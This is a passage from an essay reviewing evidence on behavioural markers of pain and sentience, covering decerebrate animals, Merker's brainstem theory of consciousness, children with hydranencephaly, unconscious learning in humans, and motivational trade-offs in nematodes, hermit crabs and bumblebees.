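- Pigeons without cerebral hemispheres learned to direct their pecks at a key for food, and to adjust their pecking to a light that signalled whether food was available. Their discrimination was rather poor, though. Mason and Lavery put the best performance of such birds and of unaware people at about 60 or 70% correct.
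- Decerebrate duck embryos learned to flex a foot to avoid a shock to the wing. This comes closest to operant learning, since the foot is not what the shock hits, but Mason and Lavery think it may only be a modified reflex.

The rats and pigeons were adjusting behaviours they already had. A 1989 experiment set rats a harder task, which was to escape from a tank of water by climbing onto a platform. Decorticate rats learned to do this, but decerebrate rats did not. Mason and Lavery take this as a sign that operant learning may be a better marker than the others. But this is only one experiment, and the decerebrate rats might have failed because they couldn't find the platform or climb onto it, rather than because they couldn't learn.

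The decorticate rats succeeded at the water task, so the loss of the cortex does not explain why the decerebrate rats failed. Anyone who accepts the task as a sign of feeling has a reason to think that decorticate rats feel, while anyone who thinks that mammals need a cortex to feel would have to count the task as another false positive.

If results are pooled across species, decerebrate mammals meet six of the eight criteria on a generous reading. They have nociceptors, tend injuries and learn about harm, and morphine weakens at least one of their reflexes. Those that keep their superior colliculi also have a brain region that combines information from several senses and probably receives signals about harm. Birch and colleagues call it "strong evidence" when an animal group clearly meets five criteria. So either the criteria are too easy to meet, or the usual assumption that decerebrate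 animals have no experience is less certain than it seems.

### Whether the brainstem can feel

The belief that mammals need a forebrain to feel rests mainly on evidence from human patients. People with damage to particular parts of the cortex lose particular kinds of experience, such as sight or touch, even though their midbrain is intact. Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually end up in a vegetative state, in which they are awake at times but show no sign of awareness.

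Björn Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) makes the best-known case for the opposite view. It argues that a system running from the roof of the midbrain to the base of the diencephalon is enough for a basic kind of experience, and that the cortex mostly adds to what an animal can be conscious *of*. To decide well what to do next, an animal has to combine information about where things are, what its body can do and what it needs most. Merker thinks that consciousness is the format in which the brain combines this information, and that the superior colliculi and the tissue beneath them do the combining in all vertebrates.

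Breathing is one of Merker's examples. People usually breathe without noticing, but if carbon dioxide builds up in their blood, they suddenly panic. He thinks the panic arises because they now have to act on the world, for instance by clearing an obstruction from the airway. If he is right, strong feelings don't depend on sophisticated thought, and pain would be an obvious candidate for one that evolved early.

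Part of Merker's evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who reported in 1954 on 750 operations for epilepsy. They removed large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to the patients, who never lost consciousness as a result. This counts against the idea that consciousness depends on any one of the areas they removed. But each patient still had a lot of cortex left, so it doesn't show that a person could be conscious without a cortex.

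Merker reviews more relevant studies, in which rats that had lost the whole cortex climbed, swam, played, mated and defended themselves. Rats that had lost it as newborns later raised their own pups. A casual observer would not notice anything wrong with a decorticate rat in an ordinary cage. Electrically stimulating the brains of intact animals also produces the most natural and complete sequences of behaviour at sites in the midbrain and diencephalon. These findings show that subcortical structures can organise motivated behaviour. They don't show that the behaviour comes with feeling, and a sceptic can count it as another misleading sign of feeling.

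Jaak Panksepp, who studied play in decorticate rats, gave a more direct argument that certain circuits deep in the brain generate emotional feelings as well as behaviour. Electrically stimulating these circuits makes an animal act as if it were frightened or enraged, and the animal will also work to switch the stimulation off. But most of the animals that worked to stop the stimulation had an intact forebrain, which could have produced the feeling in response to signals from the deeper circuits.

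The neuropsychologist Mark Solms thinks that feelings are how an organism registers its own unmet needs, and he has worked on an artificial agent with feelings of this kind. He thinks feelings arise in the upper brainstem, and emphasises that a small injury there can put a person in a coma, while much larger injuries to the cortex do not. Defenders of the forebrain view reply that the brainstem switches the cortex on, so an injury there could end experience even if experience occurs in the cortex. Merker argues that the vegetative state that follows massive damage to an adult's cortex doesn't show that experience occurred in the cortex, because the damage also disrupts the many brainstem circuits that had relied on the cortex's signals.

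Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues accept only part of Merker's theory. In a commentary published with his article, they agree that the midbrain supports a primitive kind of consciousness. But they think a sustained experience of identifiable objects needs the forebrain, because cells in the superior colliculi mostly register that something has changed at a certain place, not what it is. This may matter little for pain, since an animal could presumably suffer without identifying what was hurting it.

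### Children born without most of the cortex

The power-cable analogy applies only if there is a cortex to switch on. In hydranencephaly, a child loses most or all of the cerebral cortex before birth, often because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. With good care these children can live for decades. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with very little cortex and judged them all to be conscious. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, notes that nobody had previously documented what such children can do at home, where they interacted socially and seemed capable of joy and suffering.

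Merker joined an internet group for their families, read more than 26,000 of its messages and spent a week with five of the children. He saw them smile, laugh, cry and arch their backs, and respond differently to people they knew. Some of the children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise, apparently for fun.

Most children with hydranencephaly keep small remnants of cortex, which might explain these abilities. Merker replies that the remaining tissue doesn't match the children's senses. It is often in the visual cortex and rarely in the auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear well and see poorly. This fits with hearing that relies on the brainstem, while the poor vision may come from optic nerve damage. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled even though she had no brain tissue above the thalamus and her thalamus didn't work.

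A later survey, *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014), asked about pain directly and received answers from 108 parents and other carers. Of those who answered the question, 96% said that the child felt pain, and 91% said that the child knew the immediate family. These people volunteered through a support group, and one would expect them to see awareness where they could. However, about two thirds said that the child understood no specific words, and 19% said that the child was not aware of his or her surroundings.

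The answers about pain are weaker evidence than the 96% suggests. When Aleman and Merker asked how the child showed pain, 70 of the 85 written answers mentioned crying or something like it, and Woolf's rats also cried out. Only 9% of carers had ever seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt, which Woolf's rats did readily. The children have severe motor disabilities, so this is only weak evidence against their feeling pain. But it does make wound-tending a poor test here, because the rats that researchers assume feel nothing would do better on it than children whose parents almost all say they feel pain.

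It is hard to see what would settle the matter. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, grants that these children are awake and express emotions and preferences, but questions whether one can tell if they have experiences when they can't report them. The post suggests checking whether they have the same phases of sleep as other people, including the one associated with vivid dreams. That might add some evidence, but a sceptic could say that the brainstem produces the phases without any dreams.

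The children also differ from the laboratory animals in how their brainstems developed. Aleman and Merker suggest that a brainstem may be especially able to support consciousness if it develops without receiving signals from a cortex. The brainstems of Woolf's rats had developed with a forebrain, which was then removed. The children's behaviour could therefore be good evidence that they feel but weak evidence that a rat decerebrated later in life does.

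### False positives or possible sufferers

If mammals and birds need a forebrain to feel, every decerebrate mammal or bird that passes a pain test is a false positive. If mammals need the cortex in particular, every decorticate mammal that passes is also a false positive. On the brainstem view, decorticate animals probably feel, and their pain behaviour probably reflects pain.

On Merker's view, whether a decerebrate animal might suffer depends on where the surgeon cut. Merker's system includes the superior colliculi, the grey matter around the central canal of the midbrain, and a part of the diencephalon called the zona incerta. A rat decerebrated just in front of the midbrain loses only the zona incerta, so someone persuaded by Merker should take seriously the possibility that it suffers. The cats that learned to tell two tones apart had no midbrain and so had lost nearly all of the system,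 which makes their learning a false positive on either view. The case against using simple conditioning as a marker of pain is therefore stronger than the case against using wound-tending.

Experimenters often want to study decerebrate animals without anaesthetic, because the drugs suppress the reflexes that interest them. The animal research guidelines that Mason and Lavery cite permit this, but not for decorticate animals. The guidelines therefore aren't based on the theory that feeling requires a cortex. They allow for the possibility that an animal with a thalamus but no cortex can suffer, but not for the possibility that a midbrain is enough.

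Merker writes that parents of children with hydranencephaly often surprise hospital staff when they ask for pain relief during invasive procedures. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) recommends asking whether a being is a "sentience candidate" instead of trying to settle whether it is sentient, and regards it as negligent not to consider precautions for a candidate. A child who cries during surgery seems to qualify easily, and pain relief seems a modest precaution.

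Mason and Lavery call the experiments on decerebrate animals "highly invasive and disturbing". They recommend using plants and temporarily unaware people instead in future tests of which behaviours require feeling.

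## What people do in response to stimuli they do not notice

Unlike a decerebrate rat, a person who responds to a picture can report having seen only a grey pattern. An experimenter can also show someone the same picture both when they are aware of it and when they are not, and find out which responses disappear without awareness.

In most of these experiments, the person does not notice a cue, such as a picture that predicts an electric shock, but does feel the shock. Experiments in which people did not feel the shock would be much more relevant to pain, but they are rare.

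### How researchers check awareness

The most common method is backward masking. The experimenter typically shows a picture for 10 to 50 milliseconds, then immediately shows another image, the mask, which often prevents people from noticing the first one. In a related method, continuous flash suppression, the experimenter shows the picture to one eye and rapidly changing images to the other.

A subjective test of awareness asks people what they saw. An objective test makes them guess, for example whether a picture showed a snake or a spider, and counts them as unaware only if they do no better than chance. Researchers disagree about which test to use, as *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* (2014) points out. The choice affects who counts as unaware, because people who say they saw nothing can still guess better than chance.

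People with blindsight are an extreme case. They have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in the affected part of their visual field, yet Mason and Lavery describe them avoiding obstacles there and guessing the direction of motion better than chance. These patients would count as aware on an objective test, so blindsight is an example of unconscious perception only if one trusts their reports.

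In numbsense, the equivalent for touch, people can't feel a touch but can correctly identify where on the body it was. Birch and colleagues' sixth criterion relies on an animal registering the location of an injury. Numbsense suggests that a nervous system can register a location without any feeling there, although it involves touch rather than injury.

In sleep studies, researchers record brain activity to confirm that the person stays asleep, and they can ask on waking what the person remembers. But people may forget experiences they had during sleep or anaesthesia. The learning experiments under anaesthetic that Mason and Lavery cite also used other mammals, and the reason to think those animals were unconscious is that the same drugs make people unconscious.

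### Learning to fear a hidden picture

A typical fear conditioning experiment uses two pictures, only one of which comes before a shock. If people start to sweat more at that picture than at the other, they have learned to associate it with the shock. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (Lipp, Kempnich and colleagues, 2014) used pictures of snakes and wallabies, which were hidden from awareness in some blocks of trials. The 30 participants sweated more at the picture that predicted the shock, by about as much when the pictures were hidden as when they were visible. It made no clear difference whether the snake or the wallaby predicted the shock.

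However, Mertens and Engelhard (2020) report in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* that only 18 of the 30 participants counted as unaware on a questionnaire afterwards. They reviewed 41 experiments that tried to hide either the cue or its link to something unpleasant. Researchers concluded from 25 of these that people could learn without awareness, and from the other 16 that they could not. Experiments with better methods were less likely to support unconscious learning.

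Several flaws can make conscious learning look unconscious, including a poor cut-off for awareness. In one experiment, 8 of 10 people counted as unaware, but a different cut-off on the same ratings would have left only 4. Tests of awareness are also unreliable, so some people who noticed the link will score as unaware by chance, and their fear will look like unconscious learning.

The order of the trials is a less obvious problem, and 38 of the 41 experiments did not control for it. Researchers usually avoid showing the same kind of picture more than twice in a row, so after two safe pictures the next one must predict a shock. Someone who picks up on this will sweat at the right moments without having seen any of the pictures. As with Horridge's yoked insects, the design can produce what looks like learning.

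Thirty of the experiments reported enough detail for Mertens and Engelhard to calculate an average effect, which was medium-sized (0.49 on a standardised scale). Adjusting for studies that seemed to be missing from the literature reduced it to 0.33. A real effect should mostly produce p-values well below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 11 of the 20 statistically significant results fell between 0.025 and 0.05. Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there is no convincing evidence for unconscious fear conditioning. It may still be possible, and their review left out blindsight patients and conditioned blinking.

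Later experiments disagree about whether people can learn without awareness. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* (2023) reports that people sweated more, and their pupils grew larger, in response to hidden neutral images that had predicted something unpleasant. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, found no sign of such learning. Their participants normally felt a vibration on one hand after hearing an animal word and on the other after hearing a clothing word. Whenever a trial broke this rule, a loud noise followed. After 220 such trials, 50 people could describe the rule and 31 could not. Only those 50 showed brain activity that distinguished the trials leading up to the noise from the others.

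Everyone in that experiment could hear the words and feel the vibrations, so the 31 people missed only the rule. Awareness of the rule may have been necessary for learning it, or people may have learned it first and become aware of it as a result. The 50 who noticed the rule also seemed to be paying more attention before the noises began, which could explain both their learning and their awareness.

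Another possibility is that people need awareness to learn a fear but not to show it later. In *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*, Bruchmann, Gespers and colleagues (2026) taught 40 people that certain faces went with loud screams, then flashed the faces for 17 milliseconds, followed by a masking image. When the mask came 200 milliseconds later, people saw the faces, and those who had come to dislike the scream faces showed a slightly larger early brain response to them than to the other faces. When the mask came immediately and people reported seeing only the mask, the response was the same for both kinds of face. The effect was weak even for visible faces, so a smaller unconscious effect could have gone undetected.

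Schnell and colleagues exclude the simplest kind of conditioning because people may learn it unconsciously. If Mertens and Engelhard are right, that reason is weaker than it looks, and one could even argue that learning to fear a cue is a sign of awareness. But the results from spinal cords and decerebrate cats would still be good grounds for the exclusion.

### Learning during sleep and anaesthesia

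Sleep experiments are more relevant to pain, because the unpleasant event itself happens while the person is asleep. *Olfactory aversive conditioning during sleep reduces cigarette-smoking behavior* (Cellini and Parma, 2015) describes an experiment in which Anat Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people and released a pleasant or a foul smell with each. The smells did not wake them. When the researchers later played the tones alone, the sleepers sniffed more strongly at those that had come with a pleasant smell, and they still did so after waking.

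Learning of this kind can affect what people do. In a later experiment by the same group, pairing the smell of smoke with something unpleasant for one night led people to smoke somewhat less for several days, according to *Conditioning of the Cortisol Awakening Response in Healthy Men* (2023). If an octopus avoided a food for days after a bad experience with it, many people would take this as a sign that the experience felt bad.

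There are limits to what people can learn while asleep. *Neural Dynamics of Associative Learning during Human Sleep* (2019) notes that decades of attempts to teach sleepers words were largely unsuccessful. *Lack of frequency-tagged magnetic responses suggests statistical regularities remain undetected* (2018) reports that people in non-REM sleep don't seem to pick up statistical patterns in a series of stimuli.

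Anaesthetised animals can also learn that one event predicts another. Mason and Lavery cite experiments in which animals learned to avoid a flavour although they were unconscious when the experimenters made them ill. If the illness did not outlast the anaesthetic, the animals seem to have learned from a harm they never felt. This is a serious problem for treating avoidance of a harmful food as good evidence of feeling.

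### Working for rewards without noticing them

Some experiments test whether people work harder after being shown pictures of rewards that they do not notice. In one that Mason and Lavery describe, people knew that a stronger grip would win them more money and that the sum at stake would vary. The experimenters flashed a picture of the sum too briefly for people to notice, and people gripped harder when the sum was large. Another team found something similar with pictures of food.

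Gripping harder takes more effort, so doing it for a larger reward that they had not noticed resembles one half of a motivational trade-off. To match the fifth criterion of Birch and colleagues more closely, people would have to accept a more painful shock for a larger unnoticed reward, and do so without instructions. In the grip experiment, the researchers had explained in advance what gripping harder would achieve.

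In *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts*, Lamb, Preston and colleagues (1991) studied a reward that people apparently could not feel. Once each weekday, five volunteers who had previously injected heroin could press a lever 3,000 times for an injection. A light flashed after every 100 presses. The dose changed from week to week.

The volunteers did not keep pressing for a placebo, but four of the five kept pressing for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although their reports of how the two felt did not differ. All five pressed for the higher doses, but they said they liked the drug only at the highest dose, 30 milligrams.

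With so few volunteers, the experiment could have missed a faint pleasant feeling. The volunteers also had a long history with opioids they could feel, so the experiment doesn't show that an unfelt drug alone could have taught them to press a lever. Still, it is hard to explain why they worked for that dose and not for the placebo unless the drug affected them in some way they could not report.

Human responses to unnoticed stimuli raise an objection to the eighth criterion, which is that an animal values a painkiller when injured. If people will work for morphine without feeling its effects, an injured animal that works for morphine may not be feeling relief. The objection is weaker if only injured animals want the drug, and weaker still if the drug is a local anaesthetic, which numbs the wound instead of acting on the brain as morphine does.

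Researchers have also tested whether people can learn which action to take from hidden cues. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008) reports that people learned to respond to masked cues that predicted rewards or punishments, although they could not tell the cues apart when asked. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found such learning only when people were attending to the place where the cue appeared.

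More recent attempts to show that people learn from hidden cues have failed. *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience* (2021) reports strong evidence that people did not learn which action went with which hidden picture. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* (2022), people did not learn from hidden cues either. Their hearts slowed after a mistake when the cues were visible, but responded no differently to right and wrong choices when the cues were hidden.

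An experiment with heat worked better, perhaps because it hid the rule rather than the stimulus. According to Mason and Lavery, people controlled the temperature applied to one hand and tried to keep it steady. Without telling them, the experimenters used potentially painful increases in heat to train them, for example to tolerate higher temperatures. People learned whether or not they could say what had influenced them. Because they could feel the heat, the experiment is evidence that people can learn from a sensation without knowing they are learning, but not that they can learn from pain they don't feel.

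### What people cannot do without awareness

Someone with blindsight can reach for an object and open their finger and thumb to the right width, despite reporting that they can't see it. They can also reach around an obstacle that they don't see. They can do neither if they have to wait two seconds before reaching. Mason and Lavery report similar failures in people with numbsense. Information that a person isn't aware of seems to be available for immediate use but not for working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it.

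People who are unaware of a stimulus have little confidence in their responses to it. They are often unwilling to bet on their guesses, even when they guess correctly more often than chance. Mason and Lavery suggest testing animals for this by penalizing wrong answers and letting the animal opt out, so it has a reason to answer only when it is sure. Birch has proposed a broader search for abilities that awareness improves.

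These failures mostly concern sight and touch. Like the mirror test, a delayed test with a visual cue could therefore be evidence that a fish consciously sees, but not that it feels pain. Mason and Lavery think learning new actions is a more promising test of pain, since rewards and punishments are central to such learning.

Mason and Lavery know of no result showing that people can learn a new action when they never notice the reward, which would be the crucial test. One experiment had people choose between two buttons on the basis of masked pictures of money, but the masking seems to have failed. The closest success involved monkeys with damage to the visual cortex. After experimenters paired a signal with juice, the monkeys learned to look in a certain direction when doing so made the signal appear in the blind part of their visual field. But monkeys already look in different directions,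 so this wasn't a new action.

Mason and Lavery propose giving people a lever, a button and a switch, with almost no instructions. One would produce a hidden reward, such as a dose of a drug too small to feel, another a hidden punishment, and the third nothing. If people came to prefer the rewarding one, then learning a new action would not require feeling the reward. If they didn't, feeling might be necessary, or the hidden reward might simply have been too weak.

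### Whether feelings can be unconscious

Researchers use "affect" to mean reactions to something as good or bad. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, argue that affect can guide behaviour without conscious feeling. In one of their main examples, thirsty people drank more after seeing brief flashes of happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no change in how they felt. In another, electrical stimulation of the amygdala caused bodily changes typical of emotion, such as a faster heartbeat, in eight people, only one of whom reported fear.

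Zhang and Winkielman acknowledge another possible explanation for the drinking experiment. People who had seen happy faces also rated the drink more highly, so perhaps they consciously found it nicer. In that case the feeling was conscious, though they were unaware of its cause and mistaken about what it was about.

Other researchers doubt that people respond to emotional pictures they do not notice. Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues (2026), in *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I*, criticize laboratories for often using the shortest flash a standard monitor can produce and assuming that nobody will see it. They adjusted the presentation for each participant until that person detected the faces no better than chance. The emotional faces then had no effect on sweating, heart rate or reported feelings. However, *Early changes in corticospinal excitability for subliminally presented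 fearful body postures* (2025) reports that hidden pictures of fearful postures briefly changed how excitable people's motor pathways were. The effect remained after the researchers excluded the 4 of 22 participants who said they had noticed the postures.

Unconscious pain is much harder to study than unconscious perception. An experimenter who hides a picture knows what it shows and can compare the person's guesses with the right answer, but has no right answer to compare with a person's report of pain. If a stimulus damages someone's skin and they sincerely say that it doesn't hurt, the usual conclusion is that nociception occurred without pain. Pain is by definition an experience, so "unconscious pain" could only mean a process that has the effects of pain's unpleasantness without being felt.

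To find such a process, researchers would need a behaviour that reveals unpleasantness independently of what people say. The debate about animals is over whether any behaviour does this. In practice, a stimulus too weak to feel is unlikely to do harm, and general anaesthesia blocks most of the behaviour researchers would want to observe.

### From unaware people to creatures without experience

Even a perfect demonstration of unconscious behaviour in people would come from someone who is conscious at other times, so it may not apply to a creature that never feels anything. This concern applies to the reward experiments. People gripped harder for hidden pictures of money because they had learned, while conscious, what money is worth. The volunteers who worked for morphine already knew what it was like to enjoy a stronger dose.

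The worry is less serious for learning during sleep, because the link between tone and smell was new, though the sleepers may already have known and disliked the smells. It is even less serious when the same response occurs in a spinal cord or a decerebrate animal.

The failures are open to a similar objection. People may need awareness to remember an object's size for two seconds only because of how the human brain works. Another animal could store the same information by a process that involves no experience. Passing a delayed test would then be weaker evidence of awareness in a crab than in a monkey, whose brain is much more like a human's.

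## Trade-offs traced to single neurons in nematode worms

Birch and colleagues' fifth criterion requires balancing a harm against a reward. None of the decerebrate animals or unaware people clearly did this, but the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* seems to. It will cross a harmful barrier to get closer to the smell of food, and does so more readily when hungry. It has only 302 neurons, all mapped and named, so biologists can trace the behaviour to particular cells.

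### Crossing a barrier to reach a smell

In the earlier experiments the barrier was copper, which is toxic to worms. Beyond it was diacetyl, an odour that usually signals food. Worms are more likely to cross if the odour is stronger or the barrier weaker, as Brown and Birch (2025) explain in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*

In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) used fructose instead. The sugar is harmless, but a concentrated solution can kill a worm by drying it out. The team drew a ring of fructose one centimetre across on a dish, put drops of diacetyl outside it and placed ten worms in the middle. After 15 minutes, they counted how many worms had left the ring.

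With a fairly weak ring (2 molar) and no odour, about 30% of the worms left, since worms tend to disperse anyway. With the odour, 80% left. Mutant worms that lacked the receptor for diacetyl did not show this increase. When the team strengthened the ring to 3 molar, almost no well-fed worms left, even with the odour outside. About half left after an hour without food, and more left after five hours.

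A worm's choices also depend on the state of its gut and on its strain. *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2022) links a hungry worm's risk-taking to signals from its gut, and *Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (2026) reports that a gut infection can override the effect of hunger. According to *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025), wild strains will cross a stripe of repellent odour to reach an attractive one, while the standard laboratory strain generally won't.

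### How hunger changes the worm's response

The trade-off depends mainly on three pairs of neurons. The AWA neurons respond to diacetyl, and the ASH neurons respond to concentrated fructose and several other harmful stimuli. Acting through other neurons, ASH excites a third pair, called RIM, and AWA inhibits it. RIM excites neurons that make the worm back up and inhibits neurons that drive it forward, so fructose tends to turn the worm around and diacetyl tends to keep it going.

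Ghosh and colleagues found that hunger acts through a feedback signal rather than through these connections. RIM releases a chemical called tyramine, which spreads to ASH and makes it more sensitive to fructose. ASH then excites RIM more strongly, so RIM releases more tyramine. Hunger weakens this loop by inhibiting RIM, so the same amount of fructose produces a smaller response.

To test this explanation, the team studied well-fed mutants without the relevant tyramine receptor. These worms crossed the 3 molar ring about as often as hungry normal worms, and an hour without food did not change this. Silencing RIM in well-fed worms had the same effect as removing the receptor. Adding tyramine to the dish made hungry worms stay inside the ring like well-fed worms, unless they lacked the receptor. This pathway accounts for the whole effect of one hour's hunger. Longer hunger also works through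 other pathways, which the team did not identify.

Invented numbers can show how the trade-off could work. Suppose a worm crosses the barrier whenever the odour's pull is greater than the barrier's push. If the pull is 3 and the push is 4, a well-fed worm turns back. If hunger halves the push to 2, the worm crosses. With no odour, the pull is 0, so even the hungry worm turns back. The real worms behaved similarly. After an hour without food, normal worms still stayed inside the 3 molar ring if there was no diacetyl outside.

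Real worms are less predictable than this, because RIM's activity fluctuates and some worms cross when others don't. Ghosh and colleagues therefore built a computer model with simplified versions of AWA, ASH, RIM and two kinds of motor neuron, and fitted it to the behaviour of well-fed worms. When they simulated hunger by inhibiting RIM, the model worms left the ring more often, in roughly the same pattern as the real ones.

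*Disexcitation in the ASH/RIM/ADL negative feedback circuit fine-tunes hyperosmotic sensation and avoidance* (2023) reports that tyramine from RIM also inhibits another sensory neuron, ADL. Worms that could not make tyramine avoided concentrated glycerol more strongly than normal worms. The same chemical from the same neuron can therefore strengthen or weaken a worm's avoidance, depending on where it acts.

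### Whether such a small circuit could produce experience

In 2023 Zalucki, Brown and Key argued that the worm's trade-offs are not good evidence of experience. They first assumed that the trade-offs do reveal feelings, then asked which neurons would have to produce those feelings. Their main example was the worm's response to octanol, an odour it avoids. A feeding worm backs away from dilute octanol sooner than a hungry one. They attributed this difference to a circuit of five kinds of neuron, including ASH and RIM.

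Zalucki and colleagues then compared this circuit with three parts of the mammalian nervous system: the spinal circuits that respond to muscle stretch, the retina, and the primary visual cortex. Like the worm's circuit, each has layers of neurons between its input and output, with some feedback between the layers. But none seems to be necessary or sufficient for experience. For example, stimulating the optic nerve can make a person see light without any signal from the retina, and stimulating later visual areas can do so without the primary visual cortex. The researchers see little reason to think that the worm's circuit produces experience if similar circuits in people don't.

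This comparison is rather coarse, because layers and feedback are common throughout nervous systems, including in the areas of cortex that Zalucki and colleagues think do produce visual experience. They believe experience requires further processing by higher areas, but the evidence for this comes from humans and monkeys. As with the dispute about the forebrain, someone could accept that mammals need those areas and still doubt that worms need anything equivalent.

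Their evidence for the octanol circuit also has gaps. No one had tested how worms respond to octanol after an experimenter silences or stimulates RIM, and worms without RIM can still make long reversals. The evidence for the fructose circuit is stronger because Ghosh and colleagues manipulated RIM and measured the trade-off itself.

Worms might still have a feeling that occurs elsewhere in the nervous system, since the neurons that produce a behaviour need not be the ones that produce an accompanying feeling. But if the circuit can balance odour against fructose without the feeling, the trade-off is not evidence that the feeling exists.

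### Whether a known mechanism discredits a marker

Zalucki and colleagues also argue more generally that once scientists have found the circuit behind a behaviour, it is unclear what is left for experience to explain. They apply this to mammals too. In mice, hormones from an empty stomach activate certain neurons in the hypothalamus, which make the mouse look for food and eat. Zalucki and colleagues say only that one can't assume experience contributes to a trade-off when a known circuit is enough to explain it, not that experience has no function.

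In 2026 the neurogeneticist Björn Brembs described this as a problem for behavioural criteria in general. Brembs thinks that knowledge of the circuit discredits the description of the worm as weighing hunger against the risk of drying out, because it reduces the trade-off to "a single inhibitory synapse". This oversimplifies the circuit, since tyramine reaches ASH without a synapse and the loop involves several neurons. Brembs's own example is courtship in fruit flies, during which rising dopamine activity gradually suppresses the neurons that detect threats. A fly that keeps courting despite danger may look as if it is weighing mating against safety, when its brain has simply turned down the danger signal. Brembs warns that as neuroscientists explain more behaviours in this way, critics could define away every behavioural criterion, even though the animals' behaviour had not changed.

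An obvious reply is that every brain works by some mechanism. In humans, nerve cells that run down from the brain can dampen nociception. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* (2022) explains that this may help an injured animal to keep fighting. Nobody takes the discovery of these cells to show that people don't feel pain. If any neural explanation disqualified a behaviour as evidence of pain, the behaviour would count only in animals that neuroscientists hadn't yet studied closely, which seems absurd.

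But people can say that they are in pain, whereas for a worm, the trade-off is much of the evidence, so it matters whether the worm is actually weighing costs against benefits. Brown and Birch give an example of a trade-off made without such weighing. Parasitoid wasps lay their eggs in other insects and have to choose when to leave one patch of hosts and look for another. In some species, the wasp seems to follow a fixed rule, under which its chance of leaving depends on how many hosts it has met, rather than feeling a growing urge to move on. The wasp doesn't need to weigh the costs and benefits itself because natural selection has already balanced them in the rule.

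The reason to suspect a feeling was that the wasp appeared to weigh its options, and this rule involves no weighing. Learning about the rule should therefore reduce one's confidence that the wasp feels an urge to leave, though not because the rule is a mechanism. The worm is a less clear case, because it does combine a signal for harm with a signal for reward at the moment of choice. Whether that is enough depends on what one thinks a trade-off requires.

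### What would make a trade-off better evidence

Brown and Birch want to keep trade-offs as a marker of sentience but be more selective about which ones count. They think it would be wrong to drop the marker just because worms meet it, since nobody can rule out that worms are sentient. They object to how the worm makes the trade-off. Certain chemicals attract or repel it directly, and its neurons add up the signals. Diacetyl is not itself food, and they see no sign that the worm represents the food separately from the smell. Hunger changes the strength of the signals but doesn't seem to be part of any representation of the worm's overall condition.

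They would give more weight to a trade-off if the animal represented objects at a distance, integrated information from several senses or over time, and drew on attention and memory. They would also look for a fast, centralised way of choosing that increasingly took over as the harm became more intense. They judge that the trade-offs of rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and that those of nematodes have none.

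"None" seems a little too strong. The worm combines smell with a response to concentrated solutions, and Brown and Birch themselves note that earlier encounters with harm affect its choices. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the slow build-up of tyramine acts as a kind of memory, because it stops ASH's response to the fructose from fading. The case against the worm therefore depends mostly on representation, since a lingering chemical can make the worm more cautious without representing where the barrier is.

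Hermit crabs are a better case. They live in empty snail shells and judge them by size, weight, fit and colour, using sight, touch and memory. In *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, Elwood (2025) reviews experiments in which he and his colleagues gave the crabs increasingly strong shocks inside their shells. Crabs in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in a less preferred type left at 15 volts. In another experiment, 95% of crabs left their shells when the water had no added odour, but only 41% left when it smelled of a predator.

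Elwood argues that these results rule out a reflex, because a reflex should be the same whatever else the animal needs. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025), he adds that the type of shell affected the voltage at which the crabs left, but not the voltage at which they first flinched. This is good evidence that leaving involves more than the flinch. But the worm's crossing also varies with its needs, so showing that a behaviour isn't a fixed reflex does not show that it requires feeling. The crabs differ from the worm in how much they take into account when they judge a shell.

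Even a day later, shocked hermit crabs inspected a new shell less thoroughly before moving in, as if they valued their old one less. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (2024), Barr and Elwood shocked shore crabs in a dark shelter and varied the brightness outside. Over repeated trials, the crabs were more likely to enter the shelter if the light was bright and the earlier shocks had been weak. They had to remember the shocks to do this, whereas the hermit crabs that left their shells were responding to shocks as they happened.

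### The dispute over bumblebees

*Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which bees had to rely on memory. The bees could drink from feeders of two colours. The first colour always marked a 40% sugar solution, and the second marked a solution of 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the group. The team then heated the feeders of the first colour to 55 °C. When both colours marked 40% solutions, the share of visits to the heated feeders fell from 50% to 30%. When the cooler feeders held much weaker solutions, most bees tolerated the heat.

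The bees could not detect the sugar without tasting it, and by the last trip they landed on fewer feeders without drinking. The team concluded that the bees were choosing by colour or position. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers removed both the heat and the sugar, and the bees' choices still seemed to reflect what they had learned, which is quite different from adding up the signals that reach an animal at that moment.

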